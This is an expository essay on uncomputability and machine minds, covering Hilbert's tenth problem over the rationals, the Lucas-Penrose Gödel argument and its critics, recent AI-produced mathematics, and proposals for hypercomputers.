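Mathematicians have long asked whether Hilbert's problem is computable in number systems that resemble the whole numbers. A number field consists of the fractions, certain added roots such as √2, and everything one can build from them. Its ring of integers plays the part of the whole numbers, and for √2 this ring contains the numbers a + b√2 with a and b whole. Koymans and Pagano (2024), in *Hilbert's tenth problem via additive combinatorics*, proved that the problem is uncomputable for the ring of integers of every number field, and for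 every other infinite ring generated by finitely many elements. Levent Alpöge, Manjul Bhargava, Wei Ho and Ari Shnidman gave an independent proof for rings of integers in 2025. Barry Mazur and Karl Rubin had obtained the result in 2010, but only by assuming an unproved conjecture.

The case of rational solutions, where the unknowns may be fractions, took longer. The theorem about whole numbers does not settle it, because some equations, such as 2x = 1, have a rational solution but no whole-number one. In July 2026, *$\mathbb Q\setminus\mathbb Z$ is diophantine over $\mathbb Q$ with $7$ unknowns* (2026) still described the question as open. On 6 October, OpenAI published an unreleased AI model's proof that this version of the problem is uncomputable too (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

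Bhargava and Burungale (2026), in *A Diophantine definition of $\mathbb{Z}$ in $\mathbb{Q}$*, proved a stronger result the following month. They took inspiration from OpenAI's approach but did not rely on the new theorems in number theory it had used. They constructed a polynomial equation, of degree at most four, that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. Attaching a copy of this equation to each unknown in a given equation produces a system that has a rational solution exactly when the given equation has a whole-number one. A method for deciding whether equations have rational solutions would therefore solve Hilbert's original problem.

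Their construction uses an elliptic curve, a cubic curve whose points can be added to give other points on the curve. They fix a point P and let nP, which is P added to itself n times, stand for n. Adding two points then adds the numbers they stand for. Multiplication is harder, but it reduces to squaring because 2mn = (m + n)² − m² − n². The main step is to express in polynomial equations that one point's number is the square of another's. Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *Why should $\mathbb{Z}$ be Diophantine in $\mathbb{Q}$?*, credit the core strategy, including the use of an elliptic curve, to Thanases Pheidas, who had expected it to work.

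In 1992, Barry Mazur conjectured that the rational solutions of any system of polynomial equations, together with the real points they come arbitrarily close to, form only finitely many connected pieces. Bhargava and Burungale's equation is a counterexample because its solutions fall into infinitely many pieces, at least one for each whole number.

The general question remains open for solutions anywhere in a number field, rather than only in its ring of integers. *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* (2026) extends the result for fractions to the fields formed by adding √2, √3 or √6 to the rational numbers. In *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields*, Pasten and Vidaux (2026) cover every field formed by adding a single square root, but they have to assume a form of the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of numbers a, b and c with a + b = c.

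### Uncomputable problems outside number theory

Poonen collects uncomputable problems from many branches of mathematics. The word problem for groups is to decide, given a finite set of moves and some rules about which sequences of moves cancel out, whether a particular sequence amounts to doing nothing. Pyotr Novikov and William Boone proved it uncomputable in the 1950s. Robert Berger proved in 1966 that no program can decide, for every finite collection of square tiles with coloured edges, whether copies of them can cover the plane so that touching edges match in colour. In physics, no program can take any description of how the particles of an idealised, infinitely large quantum material interact and decide whether the material has a spectral gap, meaning a minimum energy needed to lift it out of its lowest-energy state.

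In most of these cases, the question is natural, but the proof that no program can always answer it relies on artificial instances. Novikov and Boone's proofs, for example, use a group built so that each program corresponds to a sequence of moves, and the sequence amounts to doing nothing exactly when the program stops. Someone studying the symmetries of a crystal would be unlikely to come across that group. As with the halting problem, this limits the practical importance of the results, but the broad premise is still false.

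### Is a problem interesting only if it can be solved?

A defender of the broad premise could reply that a problem that no method can solve is not interesting. That would make the premise true by definition, so no proof about equations or tiles could refute it.

It also becomes useless to the argument for machine intelligence. Step 3 becomes the tautology that definite rules can solve the problems that definite rules can solve. Step 4, that being intelligent is solving interesting problems, becomes the claim that intelligence involves only computable problems. That is close to what a sceptic about machine intelligence denies, so the defender would have to argue for it separately.

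The definition also conflicts with the way people decide what to work on. They usually become interested in a problem before they know whether a method can solve it, often because they want to find out. Under this definition, nobody between 1900 and 1970 could have known whether Hilbert's tenth problem was interesting. If somebody proved that no method exists for equations with two unknowns, number theorists would be surprised, but they would be unlikely to decide that the problem had never been interesting.

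The uncomputable problem is an infinite family of questions, one for each equation, about whether that equation has whole-number solutions. The 1970 proof showed that no program answers them all. The defender might point out that mathematicians did solve Hilbert's tenth problem, since they proved that the answer is no. But they answered only the single question of whether a method exists, and every single yes-or-no question is computable.

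A more promising reply drops the definition and claims, as a matter of fact, that the equations people care about belong to classes for which there is a method. This has some support, since *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings* describes a wide range of algorithmic techniques that number theorists are developing for special classes of equations. But nobody has said in advance which classes people will care about, so the claim is hard to test. It is also weaker than the broad premise, because Hilbert asked about all polynomial equations and people cared about that question too.

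## Recognising mathematical truths that a formal system cannot prove

Uncomputable problems count against the narrow premise only if people can solve them, and nobody has a method that answers every halting question or decides every equation. But some philosophers and mathematicians still think the premise is false. They use a theorem that Gödel published in 1931 to argue that, for any machine proposed as the equal of a human mathematician, the mathematician can recognise a truth that the machine cannot prove.

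### Gödel's theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a program can check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic fails to prove some true statement about whole numbers.

Gödel constructed a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system", but programs give an easier example. For a formal system F, let E be a program that searches through all proofs in F and stops if it finds a proof that E never stops. (E can refer to itself because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text.) If E stopped, F would prove that E never stops. F would also prove that E does stop, because basic arithmetic is enough to reproduce any finite calculation, including E's run. F would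 therefore be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, E runs forever, and F cannot prove this.

Logicians call a statement like "E never stops" a Gödel sentence for F. The 1970 theorem about Hilbert's tenth problem implies that this statement is equivalent to the statement that a certain polynomial equation has no whole-number solution.

The reasoning about E is simple enough to carry out within F, so F can prove that if F is consistent, E never stops. If F could also prove that F is consistent, it could prove that E never stops, which a consistent F cannot do. So no consistent system of this sort can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

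### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

In 1950, Turing discussed an argument from results of this kind and called it the mathematical objection. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, gave it its best-known form, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some machine can do everything a mathematician's mind can do.
2. The machine has a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. Written down as rules and axioms, they make up a formal system F, and the statements about numbers that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of F.
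3. F includes basic arithmetic and is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the machine cannot produce F's Gödel sentence as true.
5. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
6. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

If this is right, the narrow premise is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* adds that no machine could then have the same cognitive abilities as a human, even in principle.

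Lucas did not deny that machines can imitate any particular piece of intelligent behaviour, only that one machine can imitate all of it. He compared this to the fact that every number has a greater one, although no number is greater than all the others. A machine can easily print any given Gödel sentence, and adding the sentence to F as a new axiom gives a machine that can prove it, but the new machine has a new Gödel sentence. Letting the machine choose its steps at random doesn't help either, provided that every step open to it is valid. Lucas's example was a machine that chooses by counting how many radium atoms decayed in the last half-minute.

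Turing had replied in advance that a person who catches out one machine wins a "petty triumph" only over that machine, since another machine may give the right answer. Lucas answered that catching out one machine is enough. He pictured a game in which the mechanist must first specify a machine that is supposed to match a mind, and the critic then looks for something it cannot do. This is a fair answer to Turing, because a person who is a machine must be some particular machine. However, the game favours Lucas by requiring the mechanist to specify the machine. The narrow premise implies that a suitable machine exists, and could be true even if nobody could specify it.

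The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The later book puts it in terms of programs. Suppose a procedure A includes every method mathematicians have for showing that a calculation never stops, and A stops only when it has shown this. Penrose used a construction like the one in the halting proof to produce a particular calculation. If A is sound, meaning that it never gives a wrong verdict, this calculation never stops, but A cannot show this. Anyone who knows that A is sound therefore knows something that A cannot establish. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they can know to be sound. He then argued that they do not use an unknowable or unsound one either, and looked for a physical process in the brain that no computer could reproduce.

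### Knowing that the system is consistent

The argument is weakest where it claims that the mathematician can see that the Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, the sentence is true. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that F can prove this conditional too, so the mathematician has an advantage over F only if she knows that F is consistent.

Most mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, because they seem plainly true of the whole numbers. But a system that described everything a mathematician can do would be far larger and might look nothing like a list of evident truths. If someone gave her a program of ten billion lines that happened to describe her own reasoning, she could construct its Gödel sentence by following a fixed recipe, but she might have no idea whether the program was consistent.

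In *Turing Machines and Semantic Symbol Processing*, Yee reports a related objection that the system might be too complicated for people to produce its Gödel sentence. They could know that the system has a Gödel sentence without knowing which sentence it is. But a person with unlimited time and paper could produce the sentence by following the procedure for constructing it, so the problem of consistency is more serious.

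Experts have misjudged the consistency of much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Church published a system of logic in 1932, and three years later his students Kleene and Barkley Rosser proved it inconsistent.

Lucas gave several reasons for trusting a mind's consistency. People withdraw one of two contradictory statements when they notice the conflict, they refuse to assert just anything, and they have to assume they are consistent to think at all. He also argued that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency within the system, so people can still accept informal arguments from outside it. These may be good reasons for a mathematician to trust herself, but they give her reason to trust the ten-billion-line program only if she also knows that it describes her,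 and nothing in the argument shows that she could find this out.

Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that Lucas's reasoning shows, at most, that a person who is a machine cannot know which machine they are. This would be a surprising limit on self-knowledge, but it is compatible with the narrow premise.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley, replying to Lucas in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), called the argument a kind of "logical conjuring-trick". His example was roughly "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, and a machine can print it without contradiction. It hardly follows that other people, or the machine, have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks. Being unable to assert a truth about oneself may result from how the sentence refers rather than from limited intelligence.

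### Adding the missing sentences

Lucas considered a machine that constructs its own Gödel sentence, adds it as an axiom, and repeats the process without end. He pointed out that even the system with infinitely many added axioms has a Gödel sentence, because a finite rule generates the axioms. He argued that a mind can always take that rule into account and go one step further.

Turing had studied this process in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939. One can start with F, add the statement that F is consistent, add the statement that the enlarged system is consistent, and so on. After infinitely many steps, one can collect all the axioms so far into a new system and begin again. But to continue past infinity, one needs a program that describes how far the process has gone. Some of these descriptions are faulty, and no program can pick out all the correct ones.

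Turing found that every true statement of the form "this program never stops" becomes provable just after the first infinite stage, if one describes that stage in the right way. But to know that the description is right, one must already know that the program never stops, so people cannot reach all such truths by patience alone. Lucas would need people to recognise the right descriptions at every stage, however complicated, and he gave no evidence that they can.

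### Machines that make mistakes

Turing thought that a machine could escape the mathematical objection if it was allowed to be wrong. He told the London Mathematical Society in February 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (Today in Science History, *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but not what a machine can assert if it may sometimes be wrong, as human mathematicians sometimes are.

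Turing's 1950 paper distinguishes errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. A machine makes an error of functioning if a fault causes it to depart from its design, and an error of conclusion if it prints something false. A machine that works exactly as designed can still make errors of conclusion. For example, a machine that generalises from observations will sometimes draw a false conclusion.

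Some fallible machines settle on the right answer to every halting question. Given a program, such a machine first prints "runs forever" and then simulates the program. If the program stops, the machine changes its answer to "halts" and never changes it again. This does not make the halting problem computable, because nobody can tell from the machine's behaviour whether an answer of "runs forever" is final. Putnam and Mark Gold independently studied such machines in 1965.

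Lucas discussed a similar proposal by the logician Hartley Rogers, for a machine that adopts unproved statements such as Goldbach's conjecture as provisional axioms and drops any that lead to a contradiction. He replied that the machine would still adopt its axioms by definite rules, so it would still have a Gödel sentence. Definite rules may not be enough, because Gödel's theorem applies to systems whose axioms a program can list. There may be no program that lists the axioms this machine will never drop, since an axiom that has survived so far may still lead to a contradiction later. Even if one could construct a Gödel sentence for the machine, seeing that it was true would require knowing that the axioms it never drops are consistent, which is harder than knowing that an ordinary system is consistent.

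Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic, an inconsistent system proves everything, so it has no unprovable Gödel sentence. If it proves both p and not-p, then "p or q" follows from p, and q follows from that and not-p, whatever q is. Lucas objected that people plainly don't believe everything, and that their inconsistencies are like the occasional malfunctions of a machine. In Turing's terms, he treated human mistakes as errors of functioning in an otherwise consistent mind. But they might equally be errors of conclusion, which a brain makes while working normally, and Lucas gave little reason to prefer his description.

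A machine could also tolerate contradictions without accepting every statement. Lucas imagined one that, after proving both a statement and its negation, keeps whichever has the shorter proof. He thought this too arbitrary for a rational mind. He may be right, but his objection is to one rule for handling contradictions and does not depend on Gödel's theorem.

Yee makes a different objection to treating machines as formal systems. A formal system receives nothing from outside once its axioms and rules are fixed, whereas a Turing machine can receive new input and change how it works. Lucas would call the changed machine a different machine. But a student who learns a new axiom from a teacher does not become a different person, and if we count the mathematician's learning, we should also count the machine's.

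### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel claimed less than Lucas and Penrose did. In a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1951, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve by any means.

Either some machine can list exactly the statements about whole numbers that mathematicians could ever prove, given unlimited time and no mistakes, or no machine can. If no machine can, the mind surpasses every machine. If some machine can, the statements are the theorems of a formal system, and the system is consistent because they are all true. By Gödel's theorem, some equation then has no whole-number solution, but mathematicians could never prove this. They could never prove that it has a solution either, because it has none. The equation would be absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no axiom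 or idea that people could ever come to accept would settle whether it has a solution.

Both alternatives could be true, since a mind might surpass every machine and still be unable to solve some problems. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines because he shared Hilbert's philosophical conviction that human reason can answer every question it can properly ask. He did not think his theorem proved it.

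An absolutely unsolvable equation would not be a counterexample to the broad premise, because it poses only a single question.

It isn't clear that "all the statements that mathematicians could ever prove" is a definite collection. Real mathematicians prove finitely many theorems in their lifetimes, and a program can store any finite list. To get an infinite collection, one has to imagine mathematicians who work forever, and there may be no fact about which new axioms they would accept.

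The logician Solomon Feferman, who also found technical mistakes in *Shadows of the Mind*, doubted that a mind must be either confined to a single formal system or impossible to describe by rules. A formal system determines which proofs are correct but not how anyone finds them, so people could be limited to certain principles without thinking mechanically. Feferman also suggested that the principles are open-ended. According to the principle of induction, for example, if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. Someone who accepts this will apply it to properties they have not yet thought of, including ones that their present language cannot express. They follow a few fixed principles, yet no single formal system contains everything they may go on to prove. This undermines Lucas's step from a mind to a formal system, but it doesn't refute the narrow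 premise, because a machine that could acquire new concepts could apply the same principle to them.

### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument meant to avoid the problem of knowing that F is consistent. A mathematician supposes that F captures all her methods of proof. She is confident that her methods are sound, so on this supposition F is sound. Adding the axiom that F captures her methods gives a new system, F*. The supposition makes that axiom true, so F* is also sound, and its Gödel sentence must be true.

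She has derived the Gödel sentence of F* from the supposition. But F* is supposed to prove everything she can derive from that supposition, and a sound system cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture her methods. The argument works for any F, and she never has to inspect F for consistency.

The argument does require the mathematician to be certain of her own soundness. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from this certainty. Any reasoner who is certain of being sound, and who can apply that certainty to reasoning that relies on it, runs into contradictions, whether or not it is a machine. If so, the mathematician should give up some of her confidence, and she can still suppose that the formal system F describes her.

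In two papers of 2018, the philosopher and logician Peter Koellner examined both arguments by writing down exact rules for "know" and "true". The rules for the older argument include the principles that an ideal mathematician knows only truths and that she knows whatever follows from what she knows. These rules are enough to prove Gödel's disjunction but neither of its halves. Earlier work by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson shows that, under such rules, an ideal mathematician could consistently be a machine and even know that she was one. As Benacerraf had suggested, she could not know which machine she was.

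Penrose's second argument needs stronger rules, because the mathematician reasons about the truth of statements that are themselves about what is true and what she knows. If "true" applies to such statements without restriction, one can construct the liar sentence and prove anything. Koellner showed that Penrose's argument does not work in a theory of truth, based on Feferman's work, that avoids this paradox. A defender of the argument would have to find another theory of truth that avoids the paradox and in which the argument works.

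### The busy beaver and infinite proofs

Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues argued in 2006 that the human mind is a hypercomputer, a device that computes something no Turing machine can. They pointed to the busy beaver problem, whose values mathematicians have found one after another, starting with the smallest machines. They assumed that once people have found the value for n states, they will eventually find the value for n + 1. People would then eventually find every value, which no Turing machine can do.

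The argument depends almost entirely on this assumption. The five known values are weak evidence for it, and nothing in the proof of the fifth was beyond a machine. Set theory fails to prove the value at 215 states or sooner, so people would have to keep finding new axioms, without limit, and have good reason to think each one true. Assuming that they always will is close to assuming that the mind surpasses every machine, which is what the argument was meant to show.

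Olszewski makes a more cautious case, which depends on setting the Church-Turing thesis aside. If people could follow effective methods that no Turing machine can carry out, a person might be able to solve the halting problem without logical contradiction. This is correct, but it shows only that the narrow premise is not a truth of logic.

Olszewski also suggests that people seem to have already set up a system that proves every truth about whole numbers, using a rule that no present machine can simulate. This rule, called the omega-rule, allows one to conclude that every number has a property after proving it separately for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Gödel's theorem does not apply to the system because a proof can have infinitely many steps. However, stating the rule is different from using it. A machine can print the rule as easily as a person can write it down, and neither can check infinitely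 many cases one by one. When mathematicians establish infinitely many cases, they give a finite argument that covers them all.

### What machines now do in mathematics

AI systems have made it very hard to believe that finding an original proof takes a kind of insight that no program has. Many people who doubt that machines can think have this more practical claim in mind. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post by djbinder (2026) on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results, which was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

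Counterexamples, which take speed more than ideas to find, make up a minority of the AI results. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that they accounted for about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the previous decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give a similar figure for the collection that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, of which 78 were counterexamples. Each result took, on average, about three hours of the computing power available to an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscriber.

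Some of the ideas in OpenAI's solutions impressed specialists. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes comments by the mathematician Roman Sauer, who called the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems "deeply creative". Both solutions used a favourite technique of his, replacing a geometrical space with an object from another branch of mathematics.

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis together the following month. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code.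 Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet understand why.

Understanding a proof matters to people who want to use its ideas. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers could do many other things with them. But it would be odd to say that a proof involved no insight merely because people have not yet absorbed it.

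These results also weaken one part of Penrose's case. He had to explain why mathematicians could not be using an algorithm that nobody can know is sound, and he thought it implausible that such an algorithm could produce reliable mathematics. AI models are algorithms of this type, and they do make mistakes. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew three of its proofs and repaired 14 others within days. The models still produce a great deal of correct mathematics, especially when a checker such as Lean can reject the errors, so they are real examples of the fallible but intelligent machine that Turing described.

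However, they cannot settle the question of principle. Lucas accepted in 1961 that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and claimed only that each machine would miss one truth that a mind could see. Solving more problems does not refute this, because a blind search would eventually find any proof that Lean accepts, and Lucas never denied that machines could find such proofs. A long run of failures would not prove him right either, since a better program might succeed.

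A direct test would not help much. If we described a formal system to an AI model and asked whether the system's Gödel sentence is true, the model could go through Gödel's reasoning, judge that the system is probably consistent, and answer yes, as a mathematician would. Lucas would reply that the model must correspond to a larger formal system, with a Gödel sentence that the model cannot produce. But to be sure that this sentence is true, he would have to know that the model's whole output is consistent, which nobody knows.

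People and machines depend on the same kind of trust when they check proofs. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities also ran the proof through two checkers whose reliability has been formally proved, to rule out that a flaw in Lean's logic had let a false proof through. Those reliability proofs are only as trustworthy as the set theory they rely on. Mathematicians who believe set theory is consistent rely on informal reasons or on stronger axioms, whose consistency is also open to question.

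## Machines that would compute more than a Turing machine

Penrose's view of the mind requires a physical process that no Turing machine can reproduce. According to the physical Church-Turing thesis, no such process can compute anything, in a brain or anywhere else. A device that disproved the thesis would be called a hypercomputer, a term the philosopher Jack Copeland coined in the 1990s.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini distinguishes a modest version of the thesis, which covers only physical systems that compute, from a bold version, which covers every physical system. The bold version would be false if the weather did something that no Turing machine could simulate, even if nobody could use the weather to compute anything. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, regard both versions as open questions and know of no observation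 that counts against the bold one.

### Gandy's proof

Turing's clerk changes one symbol at a time, but a machine can change many parts at once. Robin Gandy extended Turing's analysis to such machines in 1980. He assumed that a machine's parts cannot be smaller than some fixed size and that no influence travels faster than light, so what each part does next depends only on a limited number of nearby parts. Gandy called this the principle of local causation, and *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) points out that his proof fails without it.

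Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, give an easy-to-follow version of the proof. They divide space into equal cubes and choose a unit of time so short that no influence travels further than the width of a cube. They assume that each cube has only finitely many possible states. A cube's next state then depends only on its own state and the states of the 26 cubes around it, so a finite table can list every case. If the laws of physics are the same everywhere and at all times, one table is enough. If all but finitely many cubes are inactive at the start, a Turing machine can look up the next state of every cube that matters, and repeat this for as many steps as we like.

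The proof needs all these assumptions. If the laws varied from place to place, the hundredth cube in a row might change its state if and only if the hundredth program halts, and we could solve the halting problem by inspecting the cubes. If a cube could store any whole number, it might change that number by an uncomputable rule. If infinitely many cubes could be active at the start, their states might already contain the answers.

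Researchers disagree about whether Gandy's principles fit modern physics. *Practical intractability* (2012), a critique of hypercomputation, defends them as compatible with relativity and quantum mechanics. But Arrighi and Dowek think that limiting a cube to finitely many states contradicts quantum theory, because even a qubit, the simplest quantum system, has a continuous range of states. They assume instead that measuring a cube can give only finitely many results, and that the numbers describing its state come from a number field, which excludes uncomputable numbers. With these changes they prove a quantum version of the theorem.

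They had to add such assumptions because the general rules of quantum theory are very permissive. Michael Nielsen pointed out that the rules allow an operation that would answer any halting question in a single step. Nobody knows how to carry out this operation, but ruling it out requires facts about nature beyond those general rules.

### Deutsch's principle and quantum computers

The physicist David Deutsch proposed a principle about simulation instead of starting from the parts of a machine. According to Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, some universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. (The principle applies to brains too, so people have used it to argue that a computer could simulate one.)

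A Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate a system in classical physics, because classical quantities vary continuously, so the system has more possible states than the machine has finite inputs. Deutsch therefore described a different universal computer, a quantum one, and argued that, as far as anyone knew, it could simulate every real finite system.

Deutsch compared the principle to the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute either directly, but a well-tested theory might contradict them. He thought even our ability to add depends on physics, because we can build calculators only if the laws of nature allow objects that behave like numbers being added.

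A universal quantum computer can simulate systems that a Turing machine cannot simulate perfectly, but it computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers. A list of 2^n numbers describes the state of n qubits, and each step of a quantum computation multiplies this list by a table of numbers. If the numbers in the table are computable, a person with pencil and paper can do the multiplication as accurately as necessary and work out how likely each result is. The list has only eight numbers for three qubits, but for 300 qubits it has about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Quantum computers may therefore solve some problems that are intractable for ordinary computers, but they can't solve the halting problem.

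### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

Suppose a machine takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter of a second for its third, and so on. It finishes infinitely many steps in two seconds. We could have it simulate any program and switch on a lamp if the program stops. After two seconds, we could look at the lamp to see whether the program ever stops. The machine could also test Goldbach's conjecture for every even number in that time.

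In *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, Müller (2011) traces the idea to the mathematician Hermann Weyl in 1927 and objects that the machine has no last step, so its program doesn't determine what state the lamp is in at the end. Benacerraf had made the same point in 1962 about a lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely many times. We could add a rule that a lamp stays as it is unless the machine changes it, but Müller argues that this leads to contradictions in other cases, such as a lamp that never stops changing.

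This objection seems too strong for the halting lamp, which changes at most once. If it comes on, it does so before the two seconds end, and we would expect it to stay on. Müller himself sees little hope of proving that hypercomputers are logically impossible.

The physical difficulties are more serious. The sixtieth step lasts less than 2 × 10^−18 seconds, and in that time light travels only about half a nanometre, the width of a few atoms. The working parts would soon have to be smaller than atoms. In 2001, E. B. Davies designed a machine that keeps building smaller and faster copies of itself, but it would work only in a Newtonian universe where parts can be arbitrarily small.

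General relativity may allow a computer to run infinitely many steps without speeding any of them up, because clocks that take different paths can measure different amounts of time. In one design, a traveller falls into a large rotating black hole while an ordinary computer stays outside and simulates a program, sending a signal if the program stops. According to the theory, the traveller reaches an inner boundary of the black hole after a finite time by their own watch, and by then any signal the computer ever sends can have reached them. If none has arrived, the traveller can conclude that the program never stops, but could not tell anyone outside the black hole.

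As Copeland and colleagues point out, this design uses two ordinary digital computers and no signal faster than light, yet Gandy's proof does not cover it. The proof assumes that each state of a machine follows from the state just before it, but the answer "never stops" depends on infinitely many steps, none of which is the last. This is a gap in Gandy's argument even if nobody could build the machine. The mathematician István Németi and colleagues have suggested that people might build one some day.

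Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects make the design fail. A black hole gives off heat and slowly evaporates, so it lasts forever only if something keeps feeding it. Surrounding it with radiation at its own temperature would do this, but the computer would then have to survive in that radiation. Particles with enough energy to destroy the computer may be extremely rare, but a computer that runs forever will eventually meet one. The traveller would hear nothing from a destroyed computer, so they couldn't tell it from one whose program never stopped. The traveller would probably also burn up at the inner boundary. Parts of this argument rest on untested conjectures about quantum gravity.

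Borsten and Kim find a similar limit for a simpler method. A traveller who accelerates ages less than a computer that drifts freely to the same meeting point, so the computer gets extra time to work. But quantum theory predicts that the traveller will feel a temperature proportional to the acceleration. If the traveller can survive a temperature T for a time τ on their own clock, the computer can gain at most a factor of e^(πTτ), in units that set the relevant physical constants to 1. For one second at room temperature, this factor is about e to the power of 10^14. The limit is enormous but finite, and speeding up a computer by a finite factor never lets it compute a new function.

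### Infinitely precise quantities

In his doctoral thesis, Turing described the first machines more powerful than his own. An oracle machine is a Turing machine with one extra operation. It writes a question on its tape and enters a special state, and the "oracle" then answers yes or no by putting it into one of two other states. Turing did not say how the oracle would work, only that it could not be a machine.

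In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland suggests how a physical oracle might work if some quantity in nature, which he calls "charge" for the sake of the example, varied continuously. The answers to all the halting questions can be written as a single number, with a decimal point followed by a 1 for each program that stops and a 0 for each that does not. If an object had exactly that amount of charge, a device that could measure the charge with unlimited precision could read off the answer to every halting question.

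Computer scientist Hava Siegelmann's neural networks can store information in the same way. They consist of simple connected units, and each connection has a weight that multiplies the signals passing through it. If a weight can be any real number, its digits can hold infinitely many answers. *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (Siegelmann, 2003) presents a model that can compute more than a Turing machine as a natural model of neural computing.

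Noise is a problem because reading the hundredth binary digit of a weight requires a precision of about one part in 10^30. Chalmers argued that random disturbances hide everything beyond some level of precision, so a Turing machine that simulates the network slightly more precisely than that can do as well as the network. Copeland replied that the precision might always be finite but have no upper limit. For each level of precision, some Turing machine could then simulate the network, but there might be no computable way to find the right machine for the next level. This is logically possible, but it requires noise that sometimes falls below any given level, and nobody has shown that any physical system behaves like this.

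Even without noise, somebody would have to set the weight. Martin Davis, who had helped prove Hilbert's tenth problem uncomputable, complained that hypercomputation only makes the obvious point that uncomputable inputs can give uncomputable outputs. This objection seems decisive against engineering such a network, because an engineer would need all the answers in order to build it. Some quantity in nature might happen to have the right digits, but we have no reason to expect this.

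Davis's complaint does not apply to machines that run an ordinary program for infinitely many steps. It also doesn't apply directly to Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards's 1981 theorem about the wave equation, which describes how sound and other waves spread. Weihrauch (2000) summarises the theorem in *non-computable waves*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. There is a three-dimensional wave whose height is computable at time 0, meaning that a program can calculate it at any point as accurately as we like, but not at time 1.

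This is possible because the later height depends on the slopes of the starting wave as well as its heights. Very low but steep ripples in the starting wave can come together from all directions and produce a large effect. Graça and Zhong (2022), in *Robust non-computability*, note that a function can be computable even though its slope is not. According to Weihrauch and Zhong (1999), in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, the later wave is computable if the starting wave's slopes are continuous and computable too.

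The theorem shows that the wave equation can have uncomputable solutions, but it doesn't show how to build a device that answers questions. Weihrauch asked whether it could be used to build a "wave computer" that computes more than a Turing machine. The builders would have to produce ripples of every size, however small, and protect them from noise. Copeland and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a suitable starting wave can occur in nature.

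### Testing a hypercomputer

If someone built a hypercomputer, its outputs alone could not show that it was doing something uncomputable. Davis imagines the unveiling of such a machine in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* (2006). The audience sees a finite list of numbers, and every finite list is the beginning of some computable sequence. For the same reason, no finite record of right answers could show that a person was doing something uncomputable.

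Deutsch had already answered this objection in 1985. We trust calculators because we accept the physics behind their design, not because we have checked all their answers, which would be impossible. We could come to trust a hypercomputer in the same way. Experiments could also refute the claim that a device solves the halting problem. The claim would be false if the device classified a program as never stopping and an ordinary computer ran that program until it stopped.

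Deutsch is right that the difficulty is not unique to hypercomputers. But to trust a hypercomputer, we would have to believe that a theory is exactly right about infinitely small differences or infinitely long times, and experiments test only finite ones. So we would need much stronger evidence for the theory than for the physics of a calculator.

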